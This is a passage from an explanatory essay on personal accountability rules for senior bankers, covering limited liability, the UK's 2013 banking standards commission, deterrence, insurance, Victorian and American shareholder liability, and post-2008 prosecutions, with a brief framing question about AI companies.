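# Personal accountability rules for senior bankers, and whether they could work for AI companies

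## Why nobody answers for decisions in a large firm

Personal accountability rules for senior bankers are laws and regulations that make named executives answer for what happens in the part of a bank they run. An executive who falls short can lose pay, savings or the right to work in finance, and in some cases can go to prison. Some of these rules are old, but most current ones date from after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued failing banks with public money and then struggled to hold the people in charge responsible. In the UK, the cash outlay on rescues peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 per person, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in *Changing banking for good* (2013). The question of how to hold individuals responsible now also arises at companies that train the most capable AI models, where many people are likewise involved in decisions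 about safety.

### Companies, committees and delegation

In law a company is a separate person that owns its assets, owes its debts and pays its fines. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company fails they lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose shareholders have put £5 billion into a bank and it loses £20 billion on bad loans. The remaining £15 billion falls on the bank's lenders and depositors, or on taxpayers if the state steps in. The executives who approved the loans owe none of it, though they may lose their jobs and the value of any shares they hold. Limited liability is useful because few people would invest in a business they do not run if its failure could cost them their house, but it also means that executives can make decisions whose losses fall largely on others.

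The way large firms make decisions makes it harder to hold any one person responsible. A bank might start selling a new insurance policy alongside its loans. One team designs the policy, the lawyers review it, a product committee approves it, the finance department sets sales targets, and the board sees a one-page summary. If the policy later proves worthless to most of the customers who bought it, everyone involved can truthfully point to someone else who agreed. Delegation has a similar effect. The chief executive hands retail banking to a division head, who hands insurance to a product manager. Managers at each higher level have more authority but know less about what the sales staff are doing.

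A regulator that finds a breach can fine the bank without working out who was at fault, and the shareholders pay. To punish a person, the regulator must usually show what that person did, knew or neglected, and committee minutes may not record this.

The lack of personal accountability may not matter. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the economic case for punishing only the firm. A firm that faces the right expected fine has an incentive to monitor its employees and write contracts that discourage harm. Employer and employee can also shift a fine between them by contract, so it may make little difference which one the state fines. The argument is weaker when an employee can do more damage than they could pay for. The firm can only withhold salary or dismiss them, and where those penalties are too weak, personal criminal liability may strengthen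 deterrence.

The argument also fits banks poorly because it assumes that a firm bears the harm it causes. The Commission found that large banks enjoyed an implicit taxpayer guarantee, which gave them an incentive to take excessive risks. In *The Commission on Banking Standards Report and Bank Incentives*, the legal scholars Black and Kershaw cite research in which banks with strong shareholder rights were more likely to need a bail-out. They suggest this may be because shareholders pressed managers into riskier investments. If so, a manager can serve the shareholders faithfully and still run the bank in a way that endangers everyone else, and a fine on the shareholders only partly corrects this.

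### The 2013 diagnosis

The Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie chaired the Commission, which had ten members from both Houses of Parliament. Its remit covered the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that bankers had manipulated, and the wider standards of British banking. The Commission concluded that senior bankers had relied on two excuses.

Senior bankers' main excuse was ignorance, which the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought was "not always accidental". It said executives realised that ignorance would protect them from any penalty, so they "donned the blindfolds". Some did not know that their bank's pay schemes gave branch staff strong reasons to mis-sell. Executives who could not plead ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the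 Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together. The two excuses formed an "accountability firewall" that regulators could rarely get through. Under the UK regime that preceded the current one, regulators had approved people for senior posts but in practice had not assigned them meaningful responsibilities.

Regulators shared the blame. A reviewer of past enforcement decisions told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that there was "a real concern within enforcement about losing cases". Staff asked whether they would win before they had investigated, which he thought misguided because they could find out only by investigating. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn noted in 2015 the odd result that the best-known censure of Fred Goodwin of RBS and James Crosby of HBOS, two banks at the centre of the crisis, was the loss of their knighthoods.

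CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, disputed this diagnosis and argued that the existing system had worked reasonably well for over ten years. It also objected to criminalising individuals for decisions that boards usually take together, and to making managers prove that they had acted reasonably. Under the Commission's proposal, boards and committees could still make decisions and managers could still delegate, but one designated person would remain responsible throughout. The Commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, later reported in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) that most people it consulted saw individual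 and board responsibility as complementary.

The fairness objection is strongest against criminal penalties and weaker against a duty to supervise that a manager knowingly accepted with the job. A separate weakness is that the Commission relied on testimony, which can show what excuses bankers made after the event but not that the threat of personal sanction would have changed their decisions. The Commission also blamed the taxpayer guarantee, shareholders, auditors and regulators.

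### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists have a simple way to say when a threat should work. A person who weighs only gains and losses will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Write G for the private gain, S for the sanction and p for the probability that the sanction arrives. The threat deters only if

p × S > G.

Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and its modern form to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Suppose a banker can earn an extra £2 million in bonuses by knowingly approving unsound loans, and the chance of any sanction is 2%. The sanction must then exceed £100 million to deter the banker, because 2% of £100 million is £2 million.

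That figure assumes that the penalty falls at once and that the banker pays all of it, but usually neither is true. Bad loans take years to go wrong and investigations take years more, while the bonus is paid in the spring. If the banker discounts the future at 5% a year, a penalty ten years away has to be about 1.63 times as large to deter as much. If an insurer or the employer covers nine-tenths of it, that larger penalty has to be multiplied by ten.

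| Chance of sanction | Delay | Share the banker pays | Sanction needed to outweigh a £2m gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | all | £100m |
| 2% | ten years | all | £163m |
| 2% | ten years | one-tenth | £1.63bn |
| 20% | none | all | £10m |

Hardly any banker could pay the first three of these sums. In theory, a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since a higher fine makes up for a lower chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell show that this works only until the fine reaches the offender's wealth. A banker worth £10 million who faces a 2% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of £200,000, a tenth of the gain in the example. Raising the fine further cannot increase that loss. The state's remaining options are to raise the chance of detection, reduce the gain, or use a penalty other than money. In their model, prison is worth considering only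 once fines have reached their limit, because it harms the prisoner and costs the state money.

The condition omits risk aversion and disgrace. A smaller threat than the table implies can deter people who dislike risk, and disgrace is a sanction even when no regulator imposes it. The condition also doesn't specify which acts should be deterred. A bank has to lend to people who might not repay, and a penalty heavy enough to stop every bad loan would also stop many good ones.

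Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect their leaders. It often covers legal defence costs, settlements and court judgments, according to *Director Essentials*, from the US directors' association, NACD. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) examined 652 American lawsuits, filed between 2006 and 2010, by shareholders who said a company had misled them. Of these, 253 had settled. Where the researchers could identify who paid, insurers had paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases and part of it in another 28%. Executives had paid something from their own pockets in 2% of settlements, or about five cases. No outside director (a board member who is not an executive) had paid anything.

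An executive can be culpable enough for a regulator to punish and still pay nothing in a private suit over the same events. Klausner and colleagues looked at 65 cases in which the US securities regulator, the SEC, had pursued the same defendants over the same conduct. In 60 of them, the SEC had imposed a monetary penalty or barred someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. An executive paid towards the shareholders' settlement in only five of those 60. The suits concern misleading statements by companies of all kinds, so they do not measure how often bankers pay for reckless lending.

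The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a comparison of several countries, found that outside directors very rarely pay damages or legal fees themselves, even though the law differs a good deal between countries. Bernard Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) write in *Outside Director Liability* that for directors with good insurance, the main dangers of a lawsuit are lost time, aggravation and harm to reputation. There is a case for leaving this as it is. The NACD, which speaks for directors, says that without insurance, leaders would have to worry about personal liability in every business decision. That worry is reasonable, particularly for part-time board members whose fees are small next to the losses a large company can make.

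Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial firms, forbids a firm to pay an employee's FCA fine or to insure anyone against one (*GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties*). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a matching ban in *Insurance Against Financial Penalties*. Firms may still insure the cost of defending an FCA case, so a senior manager under investigation can fight a long case at someone else's expense. Neither ban prevents a bank from offering higher salaries to people who take jobs with a higher risk of being fined.

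### What a manager can be liable for

The size of a penalty matters little until the law settles what the penalty is for. Suppose a trader dishonestly submits a false figure for a benchmark rate, and the head of the division never asked how the traders arrived at their figures. If the law punishes only a person's own dishonesty, the trader is liable, but the division head is liable only if someone can prove that he or she knew. If the law also punishes failure to oversee others, the division head is liable without that proof, provided that a competent person in that job would have asked.

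Not knowing about wrongdoing is a complete defence against a charge of dishonesty, so a prudent executive may prefer not to find out. But it may itself be the failure when the charge is poor oversight. The Commission wanted regulators to look at what senior people knew and did, and also at what they "reasonably could and should have known and done". For the worst cases, it proposed a crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, which would not require proof of dishonesty, though it warned that convictions would be hard to obtain.

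Under outcome liability, a manager answers for any serious harm that occurs under their oversight. Under process liability, the manager answers only if the harm resulted from a failure to take proper care. Polinsky and Shavell compare these rules as strict and fault-based liability. The strict rule is easier to apply because the state needs to know only how much harm was done. The fault-based rule requires the state to judge conduct as well, but it spares people who met the standard, so in theory it is the better rule when the penalty is as costly as prison. Luck is a further reason to judge process in banking, because a sound lender can fail in a deep recession and a reckless one may retire before the losses appear.

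Psychologists have compared holding people accountable for outcomes with holding them accountable for how they decide. In an experiment by Pitesa and Thau, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* summarises, people made simulated investments on behalf of others. Those who expected to explain how they had decided took fewer risks that could profit themselves at the other party's expense than those who expected to explain the outcome they were aiming for. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), however, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months and found lasting benefits from outcome accountability in an uncertain, changing environment. Three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks but lost its advantage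 on complex ones. A meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, found neither approach directly superior. Pitesa and Thau's experiment comes closest to a banker's conflict of interest, but explaining oneself to an experimenter is very different from explaining oneself to a regulator.

Process liability also typically goes wrong when managers collect evidence of care instead of actually taking care. British banks had elaborate risk controls before the crisis, but the Commission found that these had largely become box-ticking, with staff following the procedures and nobody exercising judgement.

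Governments have tried five tools, which address different parts of the problem. Putting bankers' own money at risk makes the people who ran or owned a failed bank bear some of its losses. Criminal prosecution can lead to prison, a penalty that insurance can't cover. Signed certification requires an executive to vouch personally for the accounts or the controls, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. Assigned responsibility establishes in advance which manager answers for which part of the bank, so a regulator is more likely to be able to make a case. Recoverable pay lets the bank take back a bonus for years after the decision that earned it.

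## When bankers stood to lose their own money

For much of the nineteenth century, the owners of a British or American bank could lose far more than they had invested in it. If the bank failed, its creditors could claim the owners' savings and sometimes their homes. Nobody had to prove who had decided what, so a banker could not escape liability by blaming a committee. But the same rules ruined many people who had never taken part in a decision. Because liability differed between neighbouring American states, and for a time between bankers in the same region, economists can test whether greater liability made banks safer.

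### What each kind of owner loses

City of Glasgow Bank, one of the largest banks in the UK, closed in October 1878. Its shareholders had paid in £1 million of capital. *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform* (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024) puts its losses at £6.2 million. The losses used up the capital and left the bank owing £5.2 million more than it had. Who pays for a gap like that depends on what kind of owners the bank has. Suppose at first that all the owners can pay what they owe.

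A modern shareholder has limited liability and loses only the £1,000 invested, so depositors and other creditors, or whoever rescues them, bear the whole £5.2 million.

Under double liability, the shareholder loses the £1,000 and also owes up to the par value, or face value, of the shares. Here par value equals the sum paid in, so the shareholder owes at most another £1,000. Together, shareholders contribute up to £1 million, and creditors still lose at least £4.2 million.

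A shareholder with unlimited liability who owns one-thousandth of the bank owes the full one-thousandth of the £5.2 million gap, or £5,200, and creditors lose nothing. If some shareholders can't pay, the others owe the unpaid portions too.

A partner is in the same legal position, but a partnership has few members and they run the business themselves. If ten equal partners had owned the bank, each would have lost a stake of £100,000 and owed another £520,000. But if each partner had only £200,000 outside the bank, creditors would have recovered £2 million and lost £3.2 million, even though the partners' liability was unlimited.

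| Owner | Stake lost | Further payment owed | Loss left for creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern shareholder | £1,000 | nothing | £5.2m |
| Shareholder with double liability | £1,000 | up to £1,000 | at least £4.2m |
| Shareholder with unlimited liability | £1,000 | £5,200, or more if others can't pay | none, if the owners are rich enough |
| One of ten partners | £100,000 | £520,000, or more if others can't pay | none, if the partners are rich enough |

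In a small partnership, as Goodhart and Postel-Vinay put it, liability matched power. Everyone who stood to lose a fortune could inspect the books and object to a loan. But a few partners can raise only limited capital, and a small bank has trouble spreading its risks. Scottish banks avoided these limits by selling shares to hundreds of outsiders while a few directors kept control. Every shareholder still had unlimited liability, so the outsiders guaranteed the debts of a business they could not oversee.

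### The City of Glasgow Bank

In June 1878 the bank published fraudulent accounts that showed a healthy dividend and about £1.5 million of equity, equal to 13% of its assets. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, a Bank of England history of the failure by Button, Knott and colleagues, reports that the bank had made three-quarters of its loans to four borrowers. They owed close to £6 million, and their collateral was worth £4.3 million less than that. The bank had supported one of them since at least the mid-1860s. By September the investors who lent to the bank had heard rumours, and they stopped lending. Other Scottish banks asked for an independent look at the accounts and then refused to help.

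The liquidators made their first call on shareholders that November, for £500 on each £100 share. A teacher would have needed more than four years' earnings to pay the call on a single share. It would have raised about £5 million, nearly the whole shortfall, if everyone had paid. Only a third of the shareholders could pay in full, so in April 1879 the liquidators asked for a further £2,250 a share, which brought the total to 27.5 times par. The holder of £1,000 in the example above owed £27,500, more than five times the simple calculation. Of 1,819 shareholders, 254 were still solvent at the end.

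Depositors and holders of the bank's notes got all their money back, which helped to contain the panic, but the damage still spread through the shareholders. Caledonian Bank, a small lender in the north of Scotland, had taken £400 of City of Glasgow shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery in Pitlochry and ended up as their registered owner. It therefore owed £11,000, which it could afford. But Caledonian's own shareholders also had unlimited liability and began to sell, and the liquidators forced the bank to stop trading before poorer people could replace them. The stoppage cost Caledonian an estimated £62,970 more.

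A court sent the general manager, Robert Stronach, and a director, Lewis Potter, to prison for 18 months for falsifying the balance sheets. Five other directors served eight months for publishing balance sheets they knew to be false. *The Economist* reported that many people were dissatisfied with such light sentences.

These directors had the same unlimited liability as other shareholders, but it did not stop them. One likely reason is that liability is a weak deterrent once a bank is deeply insolvent. If an honest balance sheet would ruin a director, he has little more to lose by hiding the losses for another year, and a lucky recovery might save him. Personal liability should deter bankers most before that point, when they still have fortunes to protect.

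Parliament responded with the Companies Act 1879, which offered banks "reserve liability", a cap on what each shareholder could owe, set at a fixed multiple of the investment. The number of British banks with unlimited liability fell from 89 in 1869 to two in 1889. In 1885 the average shareholder in a bank with reserve liability could still lose about £3 for every £1 invested, but later mergers reduced this. Liquid, low-risk assets rose from just under 30% of English and Welsh banks' assets in 1878 to a little over 40% by the end of the century, although a simple theory of liability predicts that banks would take more risk once their shareholders had less to lose. The shock of the failure and new compulsory external audits may explain the rise.

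Goodhart and Postel-Vinay think it was reasonable to limit the liability of outside shareholders, but that the Act should not have extended the same relief to the executives who ran the banks. The public was angry on behalf of the outsiders, who had little information beyond a short annual report and a false balance sheet. Some commentators at the time had proposed heavier liability for insiders. The main objection was that it would drive wealthy and able men out of banking.

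### Double liability in the United States

American law settled on double liability as a middle course. In 1864 Congress borrowed the idea from New York and added it to the rules for national banks, which held federal charters. Senator John Sherman, who drafted the clause, told colleagues that it would make creditors' protection "ample beyond all danger". Most states also chose double liability for the banks they chartered.

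*Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) uses the federal banking regulator's records to measure how much money double liability brought in. Receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks, demanded $181 million from shareholders between 1865 and the late 1930s and collected $95 million, or 52%. At a tenth of the banks they collected less than 18% of what they had demanded, and at another tenth more than 85%. The collections made up 16% of what depositors and other unsecured creditors received. Even with this money, those creditors recovered only 63% of their claims.

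In a similar calculation in 1992, the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers collected just over half of what they demanded. The total collected up to 1934 was $68.4 million, or 28.3% of creditors' losses. Their percentage is higher partly because they compare the money collected with losses, while Tufts and Tufts compare it with payments. By either measure, double liability was a useful supplement but fell far short of a full guarantee. At a 52% collection rate, it would have covered a tenth of the shortfall at City of Glasgow Bank.

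Shareholders tried hard to avoid paying, but the courts blocked one method after another. Shareholders who sold their shares stayed liable while their names were still on the bank's register, unless they had tried in good faith to have the record changed. Selling to a penniless friend shortly before the bank closed did not remove the liability either. If a holding company owned the shares, its own shareholders had to pay, and if a shareholder died, the receiver could pursue the estate. Shareholders could not deduct their deposits at the bank from what they owed.

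The threat of double liability may have mattered more than the money collected. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed through voluntary liquidation, in which the owners wind up a bank while it can still pay its debts. Macey and Miller, among others, took this as evidence that double liability worked. Managers were best placed to see trouble coming, and because they often held a large part of the shares, they had a strong reason to close the bank before it failed. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since owners also wind up solvent banks for reasons unrelated to liability.

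The Depression ended the system. Receivers demanded payment from thousands of shareholders who had already lost their savings in the crash and had no say in how their banks were run. Congress let national banks issue shares without double liability in 1933 and let them remove it from existing shares from July 1937. By then, federal deposit insurance protected depositors instead. Macey and Miller thought the country "took a wrong turn" in replacing double liability with deposit insurance. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* gives a more forgiving account, in which the rule lasted only as long as it suited shareholders and creditors.

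### Did liability make banks safer?

The study closest to personal accountability, *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), looks at bankers' marriages in New England between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a husband took over much of his wife's property, so his creditors could seize it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts at stake if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

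Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and were slower to admit losses. They made more risky and fraudulent loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. Recently married bankers may have differed from the others in ways besides liability, such as age, but age alone would not easily explain why the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. The comparison is also valuable because the people who were liable were the ones who made the loans.

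Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs (2021) tested liability on a larger scale in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, which compared around 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. They paired neighbouring states where one had double liability and the other had ordinary limited liability, such as Missouri and Kentucky, or Connecticut and Massachusetts. Within each pair, they kept only banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district. They also chose pairs in which national banks had failed at similar rates. Since national banks had double liability everywhere, this suggested that the two economies had suffered similar shocks.

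About 29% of the double-liability banks got into serious trouble between 1929 and February 1933, compared with about 37% of the limited-liability banks. "Trouble" here included closing, even temporarily, having to raise emergency capital, and being taken over, which in those years was usually a rescue. The double-liability banks had the lower rate in all eight pairs. If liability made no difference, the overall gap of 8.4 percentage points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Using national banks to adjust for any remaining differences between the states made the estimated effect larger but less certain, with chance producing such a result about 10% of the time if liability made no difference.

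Shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, so the payments themselves can't have prevented any failures. Any benefit must have come from changes in how bankers or their depositors behaved. The two groups of banks had similar borrowing and cash levels in 1928, and Aldunate and colleagues suspect that the limited-liability banks had made riskier loans or gambled more once losses began. They could not check this directly because the published balance sheets did not show what kinds of loans a bank had made.

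*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found more mixed results using state-level data for 1892 to 1930. In normal times, states with double liability had less risk-taking and fewer bank failures. In widespread crises, particularly in 1930, they had more failures. The data cover whole states, which makes it harder than in the later study to separate the effect of the law from differences in local economies or bank size.

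A more basic doubt is that depositors have less reason to watch a bank, or withdraw their money when it takes risks, if shareholders promise to cover some of the losses. Researchers writing for Liberty Street Economics (2018), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, found that double liability may have slowed withdrawals during the Depression but had not reduced risk during the boom before it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also points to Macey and Miller's finding that double-liability banks seemed able to operate with less capital. Aldunate and colleagues argue instead that depositors left limited-liability banks faster because those banks were in worse condition, and note that withdrawals can be measured only at banks that survived.

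On balance, the better-designed comparisons suggest that personal liability reduced banks' risk-taking, and the marriage study gives reason to think the effect is strongest when the liable person runs the bank. This evidence comes from small, local banks without federal deposit insurance, whose managers often owned much of the stock and knew they would have to pay for losses.

### Wall Street gives up the partnership

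American investment banks kept a form of personal liability longer than deposit-taking banks did. Most of the big Wall Street firms began as partnerships, in which senior people left their capital in the business for years and each was liable for the others' mistakes. These firms began selling shares to the public in the 1970s, and Morgan Stanley did so in 1986. Goldman Sachs kept unlimited liability until 1999, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. The partners of Brown Brothers Harriman, a private bank, still have it.

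It is unclear whether these share sales contributed to the crisis of 2008, when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed as public companies. Critics of modern banking often link the two, because the sales came first and the partners who sold out passed future losses to strangers. But the firms went public largely to raise more capital for trading, so the wish to take bigger risks may have caused the change in ownership. Computers, derivatives and looser regulation also arrived in the same decades. Comparisons with surviving partnerships don't resolve the question, because Brown Brothers Harriman does a different kind of business from Lehman. No one has found a comparison on Wall Street like the one the New England weddings provided, so the case for the partnership rests mainly on evidence from the nineteenth century.

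### Proposals to bring it back

Several scholars have proposed ways to restore the incentives of a partnership without limiting how large a bank can grow. In *Better Bankers, Better Banks* (2015), Claire Hill and Richard Painter, two American law professors, proposed that the best-paid bankers sign agreements making them personally liable for part of their bank's fines and, if it became insolvent, part of its debts. Peter Conti-Brown's *Elective Shareholder Liability* (2012) proposed that large banks choose between holding much more equity and exposing their shareholders to the cost of a government bail-out.

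Goodhart and Postel-Vinay would keep limited liability for outside shareholders but make senior executives liable for more, up to a set limit such as double or triple liability. The bank would pay executives for accepting this risk, and a special court would hear disputed cases. They have since restated the idea in *The case for tiered liability* (2025). Some people still support extended liability for shareholders in general. Miller's policy brief *Fundamentals* (2025) discusses it as an alternative or a supplement to simple capital rules.

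Opponents say that investors would refuse to buy the shares, or would demand such high returns that banks could not raise capital. Victorian banks with unlimited liability did attract plenty of wealthy shareholders, because depositors trusted them and brought them business. In 1874 they also managed with less capital than their limited-liability rivals. But that advantage depended on depositors who feared losing their money, and insured depositors today have little reason to care who is liable for a bank's debts. Unlimited liability also tended to keep banks small and their shareholders local, which would seriously constrain a modern international bank. Confining the extra liability to executives would largely avoid deterring investors, but it would make executives harder to recruit, and Goodhart and Postel-Vinay concede that banks would have to pay them more.

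Victorian critics worried most that rich shareholders would evade liability by selling to "men of straw", people with nothing for a creditor to take, as soon as a bank looked weak. This seems to have been uncommon. Acheson and Turner (2008), in *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, sorted the shareholders of major Scottish banks by occupation and found few poor ones before the failure of City of Glasgow Bank, and no increase immediately afterwards. Directors could refuse a transfer, and former shareholders stayed liable for some debts after they sold. Both safeguards would be hard to apply in a stock market where shares change hands in fractions of a second and funds hold them on behalf of millions of people.

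Executives are easier to identify than shareholders, but they can transfer their wealth, as shareholders can transfer their shares. Creditors may be unable to reach a house in a spouse's name or money in a trust. In the New England study, bankers who in effect gained a safe place for family property took more risk. Any modern version of personal liability would have to deal with such transfers, and with insurance, as British regulators already do for their fines.

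Britain and the United States both abandoned their systems because of the objection that they ruined passive shareholders. A cap only partly answers that objection, because double liability was capped and people who could not have influenced their bank still had to pay. Making only executives liable answers it more fully but raises very little money. Suppose a bank is £15 billion short and its 20 most senior people hold £10 million of shares each. Under double liability they would owe £200 million on top of their lost shares, just over 1% of the gap. Taxpayers or creditors would hardly notice the contribution, so the case for the scheme would have to be that it changes how executives behave before a bank fails. Aldunate and colleagues think their results support the idea that it would, and that the same reasoning applies to deferred pay and clawback, which regulators have since used to put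 some of bankers' own money back at risk.

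## Why the United States prosecuted so few executives after 2008

Insurance cannot protect a banker from prison, but the threat of prison deters only executives who see a real chance of conviction. After the 2008 crisis, that chance was tiny for anyone senior at a large American bank. The federal judge Jed Rakoff (2013), in *Why Have No High Level Executives Been Prosecuted*, pointed out that prosecutors had not convicted any high-level executives over the crisis. He thought it very likely that they never would, because most of the relevant crimes had a five-year limit for bringing charges.

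### Who went to prison

Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse was the only Wall Street executive who went to prison over the crisis, according to Jesse Eisinger in ProPublica's *The Rise of Corporate Impunity* (2014). Serageldin oversaw about 70 people. As mortgage securities lost value in 2007, some of his traders avoided recording the losses, and one got a friend at a small regional bank to supply a supposedly independent price that matched theirs. Serageldin received a spreadsheet of the losses that December. He later admitted that he had recognised the prices were too high, but he said nothing at the time.

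Credit Suisse reported him to prosecutors, he pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 30 months. The judge called his conduct "a small piece of an overall evil climate" at Credit Suisse and many other banks. Prosecutors at first implied that he had helped hide $540 million of losses, but by his sentencing they had reduced the figure to about $100 million, and an internal Credit Suisse analysis put it at $37 million. Merrill Lynch, by comparison, said it would lose $4.5 billion, then three weeks later announced a loss of nearly $8 billion.

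Prosecutors in Brooklyn had already tried two Bear Stearns hedge fund managers on charges of misleading investors. It was the first criminal trial of the crisis, and in November 2009 the jury took two days to acquit both men. Eisinger reports that the prosecutors had rushed to trial and had not prepared for emails that helped the defence. A former federal prosecutor told him that the defeat "put a chill" on other investigations.

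Many less prominent bankers did go to prison. CNNMoney's *35 bankers were sent to prison for financial crisis crimes* (2016) reported that the Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP), who investigates fraud connected with the bailout fund, had counted 35 by April 2016. Many of their crimes involved relatively small sums. By SIGTARP's count, prosecutors had charged 80 bankers and convicted 58, according to Mortgage Daily. Many had lied about overdue loans to make their banks look healthy.

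The watchdog SIGTARP reports much larger totals because it also counts people who were never bankers. Its *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2019) lists 278 people sentenced to prison, including 73 bankers, 82 people who had borrowed from banks and 91 who had scammed homeowners. By 2023 the total had reached 325, but the number of bankers had risen by only two.

| Who is counted | Charged | Convicted | Sentenced to prison | Source |
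|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street executives, to 2014 | not given | not given | 1 | ProPublica |
| Bankers in SIGTARP cases, 2016 | 80 | 58 | 35 | Mortgage Daily |
| Everyone in SIGTARP cases, April 2019 | 427 | 364 | 278, including 73 bankers | SIGTARP |
| Everyone in SIGTARP cases, 2023 | 474 | not given | 325, including 75 bankers | SIGTARP |
| Everyone in savings and loan cases | 1,100 | more than 800 | not given | ProPublica (charged), Rakoff (convicted) |

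The last row is the usual comparison. Savings and loan associations were American lenders that took deposits and made home loans, and many failed in the 1980s. People often compare the 800 convictions that followed with Serageldin's one, which exaggerates the decline because the 800 were not all executives. The closer match is the 364 people whom prosecutors had convicted in SIGTARP's cases by 2019. Even so, nobody convicted after 2008 was comparable to the most senior defendants in earlier scandals. The savings and loan defendants included top executives of many of the largest failed institutions, and prosecutors convicted the former heads of Enron and WorldCom after the accounting scandals around 2001.

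### Reckless lending, broken promises and fraud

Prosecutors told Eisinger that much of what bankers did before the crisis was reckless but not criminal. American fraud law punishes deliberate deception, so a banker who makes foolish loans in good faith has not committed fraud. Rakoff agrees that prosecuting executives for mere lack of caution would be scapegoating, but he doubts that the crisis was only a matter of carelessness. The official commission of inquiry used variants of the word "fraud" at least 157 times in its report. Reports of suspected mortgage fraud rose twentyfold between 1998 and 2005, then doubled in the next four years. Those figures show that fraud was common in the mortgage business, but not who committed it. When a borrower lies about their salary, for example, the bank may be the victim.

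The "Hustle" case shows that even serious, knowing misconduct may not count as fraud. Countrywide was a large mortgage lender that Bank of America bought during the crisis. After the market for subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) collapsed in 2007, Countrywide reorganised its subprime division to make better loans and sell them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Its fast new approval process was called the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, hence the nickname. The government presented evidence that three senior managers had received warnings, from staff and in internal quality reports, that many of the loans were bad, and that Countrywide sold them anyway.

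In 2013 a jury found the companies and Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, liable for fraud. Rakoff, who presided over the trial, imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the companies and $1 million on Mairone. This was a civil case, so nobody faced prison, but the government still had to prove a violation of the criminal statutes on mail and wire fraud.

An appeals court threw out both penalties in May 2016. Judge Wesley (2016), in *United States Ex Rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc*, explained the decision with an imaginary supplier who signs a five-year contract promising that every delivery of widgets will meet a specification. The supplier means to keep the promise, but production later goes wrong and it knowingly ships bad widgets without comment. That is a breach of contract. It would have been fraud if the supplier had signed with no intention of keeping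 the promise. It could also have been fraud if the supplier had sent a false certificate with the bad widgets, because that would be a new lie.

Countrywide's contracts promised that each loan would be of investment quality on the day of delivery. The government offered no evidence that anyone planned to break this promise when the contracts were signed, or that any of the three managers had negotiated the contracts or talked to the buyers about the loans. Unless someone lied when making the promise or told a new lie later, even deliberately delivering bad loans was only a breach of contract, not fraud.

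Some people saw the Second Circuit's Countrywide ruling as a blow to efforts to hold banks accountable, while others saw it as a narrow ruling about intent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bad Hustle* (2016). In *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary*, the law professor Klass (2016) thought the court had followed the usual rules but considered those rules bad. In his view, a seller who knows it is breaking a contract should have to say so, especially when the buyer is unlikely to find out soon. He described Countrywide's conduct as cheating.

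The ruling came too late to explain why prosecutors brought so few cases between 2009 and 2013, but it shows a defence they might have faced. It covers only part of what banks did. It would not protect an executive who lied to shareholders about a bank's losses or cash, and it does not rule out charges over false certification.

### Proving what executives knew

Even when a public statement is false, prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew it was false. Senior people seldom write their own statements. Lawyers draft them, auditors check the figures, and the small print discloses the risks. An executive who gave these advisers the facts and followed their advice can argue that he or she honestly believed the statement. The Bear Stearns acquittals show how hard it can be to persuade a jury otherwise, even with a defendant's own emails in evidence.

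Lehman Brothers was a more promising case. On September 10, 2008, its chief financial officer, Ian Lowitt, told investors that the bank had $42 billion of available cash. It filed for bankruptcy five days later. Lawyers at Jenner & Block, the firm that investigated the collapse, found a chart that classed $15 billion of the total as hard to turn into cash, generally because Lehman had already pledged it to other banks. At least two executives had objected to how the bank presented the figure. Lehman's outside lawyer did not know about the problem, so nobody could have relied on the lawyer's approval on this point.

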